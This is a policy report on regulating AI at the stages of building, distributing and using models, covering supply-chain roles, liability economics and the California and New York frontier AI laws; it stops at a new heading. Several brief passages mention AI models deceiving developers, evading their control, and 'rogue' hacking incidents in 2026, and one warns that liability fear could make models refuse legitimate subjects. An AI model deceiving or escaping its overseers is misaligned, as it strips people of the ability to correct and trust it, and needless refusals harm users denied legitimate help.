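# Where to control harm from AI: when models are built, when they are distributed, or when they are used

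## The stages of the AI supply chain and the laws that apply to them

An AI model is a large set of numbers, called model weights, that a computer adjusts during training until the model can produce useful text, images, code or decisions. Several parties usually stand between a model and the people it affects. One company trains the model, another may run it on its own computers, a third builds it into a product, someone uses that product, and a social network may carry the result to other people. Law can try to prevent harm when a company builds the model, when the model or its output spreads, and when someone uses it.

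Lawmakers are trying to control harm from AI at all three stages: when models are built, distributed and used. American state legislators introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy*, the Institute for Law & AI's primer for policymakers. The European Union has a single broad statute, the AI Act of 2024. Older laws written for newspapers, weapons, laboratories and web forums also apply.

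"Supply chain" is a loose name for what these laws have to deal with, because many of the organisations involved supply some companies and buy from others. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses public documents to trace business ties around 36 large model makers, and finds a network of about 9,700 organisations. Chip makers, cloud companies and data suppliers are involved before any model exists. The path of a single model is easier to follow than the whole network.

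### From Kimi K2.5 to Composer 2

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, is the developer of Kimi K2.5, which means it trained the model. Like any developer, Moonshot chose the data, the design and the training method, and no later party has comparable control over what the model can do. Developers also know the most about how their models fail, but Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that developers don't know how people will use the models.

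A company can use a model extensively before anyone outside has access to it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" versions, which developers train to comply with any request and keep for their own research, and internal systems that can read a company's private code or start new training runs. Customers and journalists notice when a public product misbehaves, but a regulator learns about an internal model's misbehavior only what the company chooses or is obliged to disclose. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) found no standard procedure for reporting on such models. The law on internal models is also unclear. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which lists the AI Act's definitions, excludes models in research, development or prototyping from the term "general-purpose AI model" until they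 reach the market, but a company can also put an AI system into service "for own use".

Moonshot then published the weights of Kimi K2.5, making it an open-weight model that anyone may download and run and that Moonshot cannot withdraw. The alternative is hosted access, where people use a model over the internet while the weights stay on the provider's machines. A host can add its own instructions to each request, filter inputs and outputs, keep logs, and cut off a customer. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2023), who traced the supply chain for copyright purposes in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, observe that model owners keep the most control under hosting and the least once they release weights, because others can retrain a released model to remove its safeguards. Releasing weights only to selected people does not reliably preserve control. Meta at first gave the weights of its Llama model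 only to people who applied for them, and somebody soon leaked them on the message board 4chan.

In this case the two routes overlapped. According to a Moonshot statement that the blogger Willison (2026) reproduced, the American company Cursor accessed Kimi K2.5 through a platform hosted by another firm, Fireworks AI, under a commercial agreement. Fireworks could have cut off Cursor's access to its machines, but the same weights were available to download.

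Cursor, which sells a tool for writing software, is a deployer, a business that builds a model into its own product or service. Here it was also a developer, because it trained the model a good deal further. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how its engineers picked Kimi K2.5 after tests of coding knowledge and related skills, continued its training on a large body of data that was mostly code, and then ran it through simulated coding sessions, rewarding solutions that were correct, concise and well engineered. During training, the model developed odd habits, such as leaving long stretches of reasoning in code comments or falling back on a single tool, and the engineers sometimes added rewards to correct them. A Cursor executive told critics that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 had gone into the Kimi base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits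 Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*.

Those critics had a reason to complain, because Cursor's launch announcement in March 2026 never mentioned Kimi. The connection came out within days, but until then a customer with a policy against Chinese models had no way to apply it to Composer 2. A Cursor co-founder called the omission "a miss" in a comment quoted in The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). Brown (2023) had already argued in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* that businesses using AI need information from further up the chain to meet their own legal duties, and a way to report faults to whoever can fix them.

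The next party in the chain is the user, who gives the instruction or receives the output. Composer 2 is an agent, an AI system that acts with little supervision of each step. It can edit files, run commands and search the web. In Cursor's own test set, drawn from its engineers' real working sessions, the median request is 390 characters long and the median solution changes 181 lines of code. So the user sets the goal and the agent works out nearly everything else. Users know best what they want the result for, but they often know little about failures that others further up the chain have already seen.

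Finally, the output spreads. A programmer ships the code to customers or, with other models, someone posts a text or an image. An intermediary, which is a service such as a social network or search engine that carries or hosts what others say, can remove or label the material but often cannot tell whether AI made it. Agents complicate this stage because a command that deletes a database does its damage as soon as it runs, and there may be no output in circulation to remove.

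Reed and colleagues conclude that no single party has a complete picture of the system. Some risks arise only in combination, so a model and a tool may each be safe alone but cause harm together. These gaps in knowledge also give companies an incentive to pass risks on to others. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cites evidence that software providers have at times left end users to manage risks over which they lacked practical control.

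### Two meanings of "creation" and "distribution"

Arguments about where to regulate AI often go wrong because people use the same words to mean different things. To an engineer, "creating AI" means training a model. A lawyer may take "creation" to mean making content, such as writing a post, as in *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* (1996), the American statute on online services, which defines an "information content provider" as anyone responsible, even in part, for the "creation or development of information". Someone who wants the law to "stop the creation of deepfakes" might therefore mean banning the model or punishing the person who asks it for a fake.

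With generative AI, using a model and creating an output are the same event. When a person asks a model for an image, the model generates it, so a rule against creating that image regulates the use of the model.

Who legally created the output is a separate and harder question. Lee and colleagues describe three possible relationships between user and system. The user may drive the process while the system responds passively, like a web host. The system may do the work while the user resembles someone watching a broadcast. Or the two may act together, like a patron and a painter on a commissioned picture. They argue that none of these is right in general, and that the answer depends on the request, the system's design and how its owner markets it. That seems correct, since a user who types "a big dog" leaves almost every choice to the system, while one who writes a paragraph describing a real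 person in a particular pose leaves it rather few.

"Distribution" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to a model or to an output. Moonshot distributed a model when it published weights, which gave others the means to make any number of outputs before they had started using the model. Someone who posts an AI-generated picture is distributing a single output after the model has been used.

In the rest of this report, the *creation stage* is when a company trains, tests and uses a model internally, before anyone outside has access. The *distribution stage* covers releasing model weights, selling access to a model, and carrying its outputs on platforms, and we will specify which of these we mean. The *use stage* is when a person or business runs the model for a purpose or acts on its output. An employee's use of an unreleased model belongs to the creation stage, because outsiders have no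 access to it and can see little of it.

The names of the parties need the same care, since the AI Act's "deployer" is roughly everyone else's professional user.

| What the party does | Term used here | Term in the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a model | Developer | Provider |
| Builds a model into its own product | Deployer | Provider of the resulting system ("downstream provider") |
| Runs that product at work | User | Deployer |
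| Runs that product in private life | User | None |
| Carries or hosts other people's content | Intermediary | None for that activity |

*Actors*, by the Austrian regulator RTR, explains that EU legislators borrowed many of these roles from product safety law, which is also why the people an AI system affects are not "actors" under the Act. American usage differs again. California's frontier AI statute, SB 53, places duties on a developer "deploying" a new model, as quoted in the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). In the expert survey *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a deployer can be an organisation that uses the system only internally.

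### Four older bodies of law

*Intermediary liability* is the set of rules on when a service is legally responsible for what other people say through it. It applies at the distribution stage, to outputs. Section 230 was a response to a problem of the 1990s. An online service that moderated its users' posts risked being treated as the publisher of those posts, which gave it a reason not to moderate at all.

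*Export controls* require companies to get a government's permission before sending listed goods, software or technical knowledge to certain countries or people. Governments created them to keep militarily useful technology from rival states. For AI, they apply mainly at the distribution stage, to models and access to them, and earlier in the supply chain, to chips. The United States has restricted chip exports since 2022.

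*Publication law* covers what a government may stop people from publishing and when publishers are liable for what they have published, for example for defamation. It developed around the printing press, when the main fear was that censors would review texts before publication. It applies to the distribution of outputs, and perhaps of weights, if publishing them counts as speech. In the United States it also limits the other bodies of law. In *Section 230*, an overview for Congress, Brannon and Holmes (2024) judge that without Section 230 the First Amendment would still block some claims against online services, though probably fewer than the statute does now.

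*Dual-use research rules* govern experiments whose results could be used in medicine or in weapons. The central problem is research that makes a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it. The rules apply mostly at the creation stage, through review before an experiment begins, because nobody can withdraw a method once others have learned it.

None of the four mainly targets the use stage. Ordinary criminal law and liability law are the main controls on harm at that stage.

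### Advance rules and liability

An advance rule is a duty, licence or ban that applies before any harm has happened. Examples include mandatory testing before release and compute thresholds, which are rules that apply once training has used more than a set number of arithmetic operations. Liability is a duty to pay for harm afterwards. The prospect of paying also deters harm, so the two partly overlap. A fine can be part of either approach. California can seek up to $1 million from a developer that fails to follow its own safety framework. The Institute for Law & AI classes this as liability, but it is better understood as the penalty for breaking an advance rule, because the state need not show that anyone suffered harm.

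The case for acting in advance is strongest when harm is fast or irreversible, since compensation does little to repair a rigged election or a death. The drawback is that lawmakers must predict the harm, which is difficult with a technology that has so many uses. Liability lets courts learn from real cases, but victims bear the loss until they win, and people whose individual losses are too small to justify a lawsuit may never be compensated. Liability also does not deter parties that are judgment-proof, meaning they are too poor, too distant or too hard to identify to be made to pay.

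Under *negligence*, the defendant pays only for carelessness. The American judge Learned Hand gave the classic formula in 1947. Let B be the cost of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Leaving out the precaution is careless if

B < P × L.

Suppose a filter costs a deployer $40,000 and would prevent a $1 million loss. If the chance of that loss is 5 per cent, the expected harm is $50,000, so the deployer should have bought the filter. At 3 per cent, the expected harm is $30,000, so the deployer was not careless and the victim bears the loss.

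*Strict liability* changes that second result because it does not depend on carelessness or intent. The deployer pays the $1 million if the harm occurs, whether or not the filter was worth buying. *Product liability* applies to the makers and sellers of defective products. It is strict in that the victim must prove the product was defective, but not that anyone was careless. In American law, whether a design was defective often depends on whether a reasonable alternative was available, which makes the test much like the one for negligence. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to manufacturers of defective software and components.

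Negligence is especially hard to apply to AI because it covers only harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen. Reed and colleagues, drawing on the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, suggest that many AI errors can't be foreseen in this way, and agents that choose their own methods make the problem worse. Strict liability avoids this problem, but it makes developers liable for uses they neither knew of nor controlled.

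To decide who should pay for a harm, lawyers often look for the least-cost avoider, the party that could have prevented it most cheaply (the one with the smallest B in Hand's formula). The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a user who relies on false medical advice from a chatbot. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the deployer could have added warnings, the platform could have labelled the text, and the user could have checked it. Lawyers can disagree about which of these precautions was cheapest, and the answer can change as the technology does.

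### Tests for a control

A control can fail because it does not work, or because the state had no business imposing it in that form. *Tractability* is the practical side:

- Can the authority find the people, models or acts that the control covers, and see whether they comply?
- How hard is it to evade, for instance by moving abroad or switching to an open-weight model?
- Does it take effect before the harm, or soon enough to limit it?
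- Does it cost less than the harm it prevents, counting the useful activity it stops?

The Institute for Law & AI stresses that the certainty of being caught deters far more than the severity of the penalty. A large fine is therefore a weak deterrent if no agency has the staff to pursue it.

*Legitimacy* concerns the use of public power:

- Does a law actually authorise the control?
- Is it proportionate to the harm, or would something narrower do?
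- Does it respect freedom of speech? Federal courts blocked election-deepfake laws in Hawaii and California because their breadth threatened parody and satire.
- Can those it binds learn the reasons and challenge it before an independent body?

A cloud company can cut off a customer's computing in real time, so an order to do so would be very easy to carry out. But the same speed would also help an official who wanted to punish a company that the governing party dislikes.

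## The arguments for controlling models, access or uses

People who agree that AI can do serious harm disagree about where the law should step in. Some would regulate only how people use AI. Others would also limit what models developers may build or who may have access to them. A third group expects capable models to be widely available whatever the law says, and wants to make society better able to withstand misuse and accidents.

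### Regulating uses

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, argues for regulating uses in a passage quoted by the blogger Willison (2024). He says that the developer of a model can no more guarantee that nobody will misuse it than the maker of a web browser or a calculator can. If the law made developers liable for misuse, he argues, only "big businesses with well funded legal teams" could afford to produce general tools. He wants legislators to regulate the highest-stakes applications, such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

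The comparison with a calculator fits open-weight models better than hosted ones, because a calculator's maker never sees the sums, while a company that hosts a model receives every request and can refuse some. But the company can receive a request without knowing its purpose. *Why the DEFIANCE Act and FTC Ban on Fake Product Reviews*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the example of fake reviews, which the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, has banned. A model has no obvious way to distinguish a real customer who wants help writing a review from a spammer. A shopping site can at least check whether the reviewer bought the product.

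Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, generalize this point. When a company builds a system for one task, such as scoring loan applications, testers can hold back some past cases and compare the system's predictions with what happened. A general-purpose model has no single task to test, so evaluators measure broad abilities, often with multiple-choice questions that hardly resemble the work people give the model. The results can also change once a deployer trains the model further or instructs it differently.

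A regulator who wants one rule for every use has to rely on features that all uses share, such as the amount of computing that went into training. Those features are easy to measure but are weak indicators of danger, so the rules end up "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". A compute threshold can miss a misinformation bot that took little computing to train and cover a harmless climate model that took a lot. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a similar objection when he vetoed a bill on large models in 2024. Companies can also avoid a technical rule by changing their methods. Wang and colleagues point to the EU's law on genetically modified crops, which covers one technique, recombinant DNA. Seed producers switched to using chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations, which may be at least as risky.

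Perault (2025) wrote *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* for the investment firm a16z, which has a financial interest in light duties on AI developers. The paper argues that governments have long regulated technology by how people use it, and that no single law covers how companies build computers. This pattern holds for computers but not for technology in general. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, reply that most regulated products face rules at several stages. A drug company must show that a medicine is safe enough to sell, a doctor must prescribe it properly, and the patient may not resell it. Aircraft makers, airlines and pilots also have separate duties.

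American state legislators already focus mostly on later stages. *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble*, a review of state bills by the International Center for Law & Economics, found that most of this activity does not regulate how companies build AI systems. Howell (2026) defends a milder version of the position in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, arguing that managing risk in the industries that apply AI matters as much as managing the risks of the most advanced models, and that developers can't do it alone.

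The incidents of 2026 have raised doubts about regulating only the uses of AI. In *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, Dhar and Sedoc (2026) argue that because nobody can guarantee an AI system will act as people intend, law and company monitoring should limit how these systems are used and the consequences of that use. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) start from a similar premise but conclude that policymakers need to oversee how developers run tests, since developers can't guarantee how a model will behave during one. They attribute several cyberattacks in the summer of 2026 to companies' own experiments on models that no third party could yet use. Rules that bind only customers would not cover such experiments, because the models don't have customers yet.

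### Restricting models and access

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) makes the most careful early case for restrictions, focusing on deliberate misuse. It breaks a misuse into steps, which it calls the Misuse Chain. Someone acquires the necessary capabilities and carries out the misuse, the harm reaches its victims, and others respond. With a fraudulent email, for example, a developer can limit what the model will write, a mail provider can filter the message, and the police can pursue the sender.

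Anderljung and Hazell accept that restricting capabilities is "often a blunt tool", because the developer acts so far in advance of the harm. A question about the best way to break into a network might come from a criminal or from the person responsible for protecting it. Nearly every restriction therefore stops some good uses along with the bad ones, and they propose comparing the two with a formula. In slightly simplified form, it is

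(harm from all misuses ÷ value of all uses) × (share of that harm prevented ÷ share of that value lost).

If the result is above 1, the restriction prevents harm that outweighs the value it destroys, before counting the cost of running it. Suppose there is one misuse for every 1,000 legitimate uses, and each misuse does 100 times as much harm as a legitimate use does good. The first ratio is 0.1. A filter that stops 80 per cent of misuses and 2 per cent of legitimate uses has a second ratio of 40, so the result is 4 and the filter is worthwhile. If it stops 10 per cent of legitimate uses, the result falls to 0.8 and the filter does more harm than good. Whether a filter is worthwhile therefore depends heavily on how often it makes mistakes, and Anderljung and Hazell thought the image filters of 2023 made many. Such a filter might refuse a request that mentioned the breast stroke, yet allow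 one for a horse lying in "a puddle of red liquid".

Anderljung and Hazell conclude that restricting capabilities makes sense when later measures are insufficient, the potential harm is large, and a targeted restriction is available. Their clearest example is a drug-discovery program that two researchers redirected in 2021 to look for toxic molecules. Within hours it had listed more than 40,000, some of them predicted to be deadlier than known chemical weapons. Defending against a chemical attack is hard and punishment comes too late, so Anderljung and Hazell would offer such programs only through hosted access, with filters, logs and an approval process for legitimate research. But the two researchers had used public data and software and an ordinary laptop, so a determined person could build another version. Anderljung and Hazell reply that reducing the number of people able to cause harm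 is still worthwhile, and add that checks by companies that make chemicals to order probably matter more.

Wang and colleagues generally oppose rules aimed at models, but they allow an exception very similar to the other paper's test. They would accept a technical threshold if rules on uses are demonstrably impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology itself, and the rule's benefits outweigh its harms. They also say that companies at the start of the supply chain should not escape responsibility for what happens later. So the two papers disagree less about the test than about how many risks pass it. Restrictions on models will appeal to someone who thinks AI could soon help an amateur make a biological weapon, but not to someone who worries mainly about biased hiring or fake reviews.

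Anderljung's later work with Ritchie and Rachman relies more on what developers can do. Developers are better placed than their customers to find a dangerous capability, and can respond by changing the training data or training the model to refuse. Ritchie and colleagues also argue, more speculatively, that if thousands of products depend on a handful of models, one flaw could spread through the economy. Governments supervise large banks directly for a similar reason.

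These arguments assume that restricting the leading models will keep dangerous capabilities scarce. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) gives a reason to doubt this. In its mathematical model, extra computing power brings diminishing returns, so the largest models' advantage over modest ones shrinks until people with little money have much the same capabilities. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) points out that others can make a finished model more capable by changing how they use it or what they connect it to, and that its developer can't test every combination in advance. Neither paper shows that restrictions are useless, but they suggest that a restriction keeps capabilities scarce only for a time, perhaps a short one, and that its value depends on what defenders do in that time.

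The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes regulating large developers as companies, the way governments regulate insurers and financial firms, whose products also change quickly. Regulators would not have to define a dangerous model, and the rules could cover experiments inside the company. They would do little about a small firm that downloads an open-weight model and adapts it.

### Building resilience

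Resilience is society's ability to absorb misuse and accidents without severe damage and to recover from them. Its supporters do not rely on keeping capable AI scarce. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capable models to remain widely available, so they look for protection beyond training models to behave well and limiting who has them. They call resilience "the most neglected component today" and say it must become central.

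Their title refers to a chart that plots how transformative AI is against how much people and organisations will slow its effects. Many chief executives of AI companies think AI is transformative and will overcome those obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues observe that some of the industry's fiercest critics agree, and so concentrate on slowing the technology down. People in the opposite corner treat existing professions and procedures as fixed and try to limit the adoption of AI. Kapoor and colleagues place themselves, with few others, in the corner where AI is transformative but institutions determine how quickly its effects arrive. For instance, if AI speeds up drug discovery, clinical trials will still take years, so they want to know how to make trials faster without making them less safe.

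*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, had already provided a basis for this. It counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

Resilience has reduced email spam without governments having to restrict who could write an email. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate by researchers at Microsoft and Google that people would encounter 300 times as much spam if firms did not invest in stopping it. A smaller example began in 2019, when a Harvard student used GPT-2, an early language model, to submit 1,001 comments to a consultation on Idaho's public health insurance. Officials took the comments seriously until the student told them a model had written them. Partly in response, the American government's main website for public comments added tests to screen out automated submissions. These tests have an advantage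 over rules for developers because they work whichever model the sender used.

Resilience also has limits. Anderljung and Hazell point out that when defence is very difficult, as with nuclear weapons, governments try to keep the capability scarce. Defences take time to build, and Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky warn in *Load-Bearing* (2026) that American critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks. The owner of a power station also has too little reason to spend money on protection if most of the benefit goes to other people.

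Resilience may no longer be neglected, at least in funding. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has pledged $25 billion to making society more resilient to AI (Woollaston, 2026, *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*). Deciding what that money should buy is harder, and Kapoor and colleagues are founding a research organisation partly to work on that question.

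### The least-cost avoider

Part of this dispute is about who can prevent a given harm at the lowest cost. Law and economics compares the answers by looking for the rule that minimises the cost of precautions plus the expected cost of accidents. *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm* (Li, Faure and Havu, 2022) applies this approach to AI and treats deterrence as the main purpose of liability. It discusses a report by an EU expert group, which recommended in 2019 that losses should fall on the "cheapest cost-avoiders or cheapest insurance-takers".

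American law, for example, lets credit card holders challenge unauthorised charges above $50, so financial institutions bear most of the cost of fraud and have a reason to invest in security that no individual customer could build.

An invented example shows how the reasoning works for AI. An accident would cost its victims 1,000 and has a 10 per cent chance of happening, so the expected loss is 100. The developer can take a precaution that costs 20 and cuts the chance by 60 per cent, to 4 per cent. The deployer can take one that costs 10 and halves the chance, to 5 per cent. If both act, the chance falls to 2 per cent, assuming each precaution works equally well with or without the other. In a second situation, users can remove the developer's precaution, as they often can with an open-weight model, so on average it cuts the chance by only 10 per cent. The table gives the cost of precautions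 plus the expected loss in each situation.

| Who takes a precaution | Developer's precaution cuts the chance by 60% | Developer's precaution cuts the chance by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 + 100 = 100 | 0 + 100 = 100 |
| Developer alone | 20 + 40 = 60 | 20 + 90 = 110 |
| Deployer alone | 10 + 50 = 60 | 10 + 50 = 60 |
| Both | 30 + 20 = 50 | 30 + 45 = 75 |

When the developer's precaution is durable, looking for a single least-cost avoider gives the wrong answer. Either party acting alone reduces the total to 60, but both acting together reduce it to 50. A negligence rule that covers both can achieve this lower total. If the deployer has already acted, the developer's precaution costs 20 and prevents 30 of expected loss, so omitting it is negligent under Learned Hand's formula. The same is true of the deployer's precaution, which costs 10 and prevents 20 once the developer has acted.

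When users can remove the developer's precaution, the best result is for the deployer to act alone. Requiring both to act raises the total from 60 to 75, and requiring only the developer to act is worse than doing nothing. Howard's argument is strong in this situation and much weaker in the first, although the only difference between them is the durability of the developer's precaution.

In theory, the parties could reach the best result by contract, whoever is liable. In the first situation, a deployer that was liable for accidents would pay the developer 20 for a precaution that saved it 30. Li and colleagues explain that this often fails because the parties know different things about the system, bargaining is expensive, and the victim may be a stranger to all of them. A developer that has published its weights may not even know who its deployers are.

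Courts can also struggle to assign responsibility after the fact. In American product liability, the supplier of a component is generally liable only if the component was defective, if building it into the product made it defective, or if the supplier played a substantial part in that work. Wang and colleagues point out that to apply this rule, a court must be able to tell the component from the product. Once a deployer has trained a model further, the two are hard to separate, and working out which company caused a failure becomes slow and expensive.

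### Parties that cannot pay

Liability deters only if the liable party has enough to lose. In the second situation, where the deployer alone should act, suppose the deployer is strictly liable but has assets of only 150. An accident still costs the victims 1,000, but the deployer can lose at most 150. The precaution would cut its expected payment from 15 (10 per cent of 150) to 7.5 (5 per cent). That saves the deployer less than the 10 the precaution costs, so it leaves the precaution out, even though this would have prevented 50 of expected loss. Taking the precaution would make financial sense only if the deployer had assets of at least 200.

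This is the judgment-proof problem, and raising the damages does not solve it. A negligence rule works somewhat better than strict liability because a careful deployer owes nothing. Taking the precaution would then save the deployer the full 15, and deterrence would fail only if the deployer had assets below 100. But a victim would have to prove that the deployer was careless.

One remedy is compulsory insurance, since an insurer that has to cover the full 1,000 will charge less to a deployer that takes the precaution. Another is an advance rule that requires the precaution. A third is to make the developer liable as well. In this example the developer's own precaution is still a waste of money, but the developer could spend 10 to have the deployer's precaution installed and save itself 50. This works best with hosted access, where the developer knows its customers and can cut off one that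 refuses. The developer's ability to get deployers to take precautions is the best economic reason for holding it responsible even when someone else is the least-cost avoider.

The same calculation applies to resilience. If potential victims keep backups that reduce the loss from 1,000 to 400, the expected loss falls from 100 to 40, as it does with the developer's durable precaution. Backups also reduce the loss when the attacker is never identified.

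### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that somebody could pay 1,000. No company could pay for a pandemic or the collapse of a country's electricity supply, so even the richest developer is judgment-proof against losses of that size. Wang and colleagues accept that remedies after the event may be inadequate for such harms, which strengthens the case for rules set in advance.

The numbers are also known in advance, which is almost never true in practice. A developer may not know whether a safeguard cuts the chance of an accident by 60 per cent or by 10, and the right rule depends on which it is. Li and colleagues warn that opaque systems make it harder to estimate the probability of harm, and that there may be more accidents in which everyone behaved properly.

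Benefits to other people are also missing from the developer's calculation. Ritchie and colleagues think that users, rather than developers, may capture most of the economic value of AI. Suppose a model earns its developer 50, gives users another 200 of value, and causes 60 of expected harm. A developer liable for all the harm will withdraw the model because its liability exceeds its earnings, and society will lose a net benefit of 190. This is part of Howard's worry about general tools.

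Of the things a cost-benefit comparison leaves out, speech is the hardest to add. A developer that fears liability can make its model refuse difficult subjects, and the Institute for Law & AI warns that such caution would make models less useful for teaching and research. Assigning a monetary value to each refused answer and adding it to the cost of the precaution would not adequately protect speech, because a right to speak or to receive information would mean little if the state could override it whenever doing so slightly reduced the total cost.

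## Duties on developers set by training compute

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic harm from the largest AI models, but Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later. A milder California law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both laws cover models trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

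### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and cost more than $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, secure the weights against theft and make sure it could shut the model down completely. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of $500 million in damage, and outside auditors would have checked their compliance every year. Myrow (2024), in *California could be the first state to require standards for powerful AI*, summed up the bill as a duty to test large models to make sure they don't harm people. The bill's text on LegiPlex, a legislative database, also provided for a Board of Frontier Models and yearly regulations updating which models the law covered.

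Newsom objected that the bill would have applied the same strict rules to a large model whether people used it in a high-risk setting or for something basic, and would have exempted smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous. His objection about use is weak for the harms the bill addressed, because a developer has to decide whether to release a model before it knows who will use it. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous wherever a malicious person can reach it. His objection about size was better, and evidence from 2026 has strengthened it.

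In his veto message, quoted in a California State Assembly analysis of SB 53, Newsom also said that any framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". He convened a working group, which reported in June 2025, and signed SB 53 that September. The new law has the same 10^26 threshold as the old bill and also applies however people use the model. It differs mainly in imposing much lighter duties.

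### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained one or started to. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

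The law covers "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

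A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses these risks, what it does about them and how it protects unreleased weights. The developer writes its own framework but must follow it, and must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model. SB 53 also applies at the creation stage, because the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its frontier models internally, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger.

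Smaller frontier developers must publish a short report on each new model and report serious incidents. But the section on fines covers only large developers, so smaller ones face no fine under that section for ignoring these duties. The law does not let California forbid the release of a model.

SB 53's definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. Theft of weights and loss of control count only if they cause death or bodily injury. The other two categories are harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke deception. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's hacking incident in the summer of 2026, and the narrow definition helps explain why.

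The legislature narrowed the bill in response to opposition. According to a committee analysis by the California State Assembly (2025), it dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. It also removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

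New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She complained that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, signed in March 2026, brought the act close to California's law. The main remaining differences are that New York requires faster incident reports and sets higher fines for repeat violations. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by Pozza, Scott and White, calls the faster reporting a marked departure from the Californian law, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* sets out the fines.

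| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, as amended) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | General-purpose, over 10^26 operations | Same |
| Heavier duties | Revenue over $500 million | Same |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
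| Who can sue for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Agency | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services, with power to make rules |
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute's comparison of the three states. California may go further. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps in November on "mandatory safety standards and oversight".

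### Why 10^26

The threshold of 10^26 operations came from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to tell the government about models trained with more computation than that. No known model had reached that level at the time. Outside estimates put GPT-4, then the strongest model, at about 2 × 10^25 operations. The threshold therefore applied to the next generation of models, before anyone had seen their abilities or found models at that level to be dangerous. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the state bills and a 2025 export rule kept the same threshold.

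Compute is a plausible proxy because, if developers keep their methods the same, models trained with more of it are more capable. A developer can also estimate it in advance with a common rule of thumb for the first and usually largest stage of training:

operations ≈ 6 × (weights used for each piece of text) × (pieces of text in the training data).

A model that uses 500 billion weights and trains on 30 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) needs about 9 × 10^25 operations. That leaves about 10^25 for later training before the model reaches the threshold of 10^26. The company therefore knows before it starts training whether the law will apply, and a university laboratory or small startup can be fairly sure that the law won't apply to them. SB 53's stated aim is to track the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies whose systems are less advanced.

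### What the threshold misses

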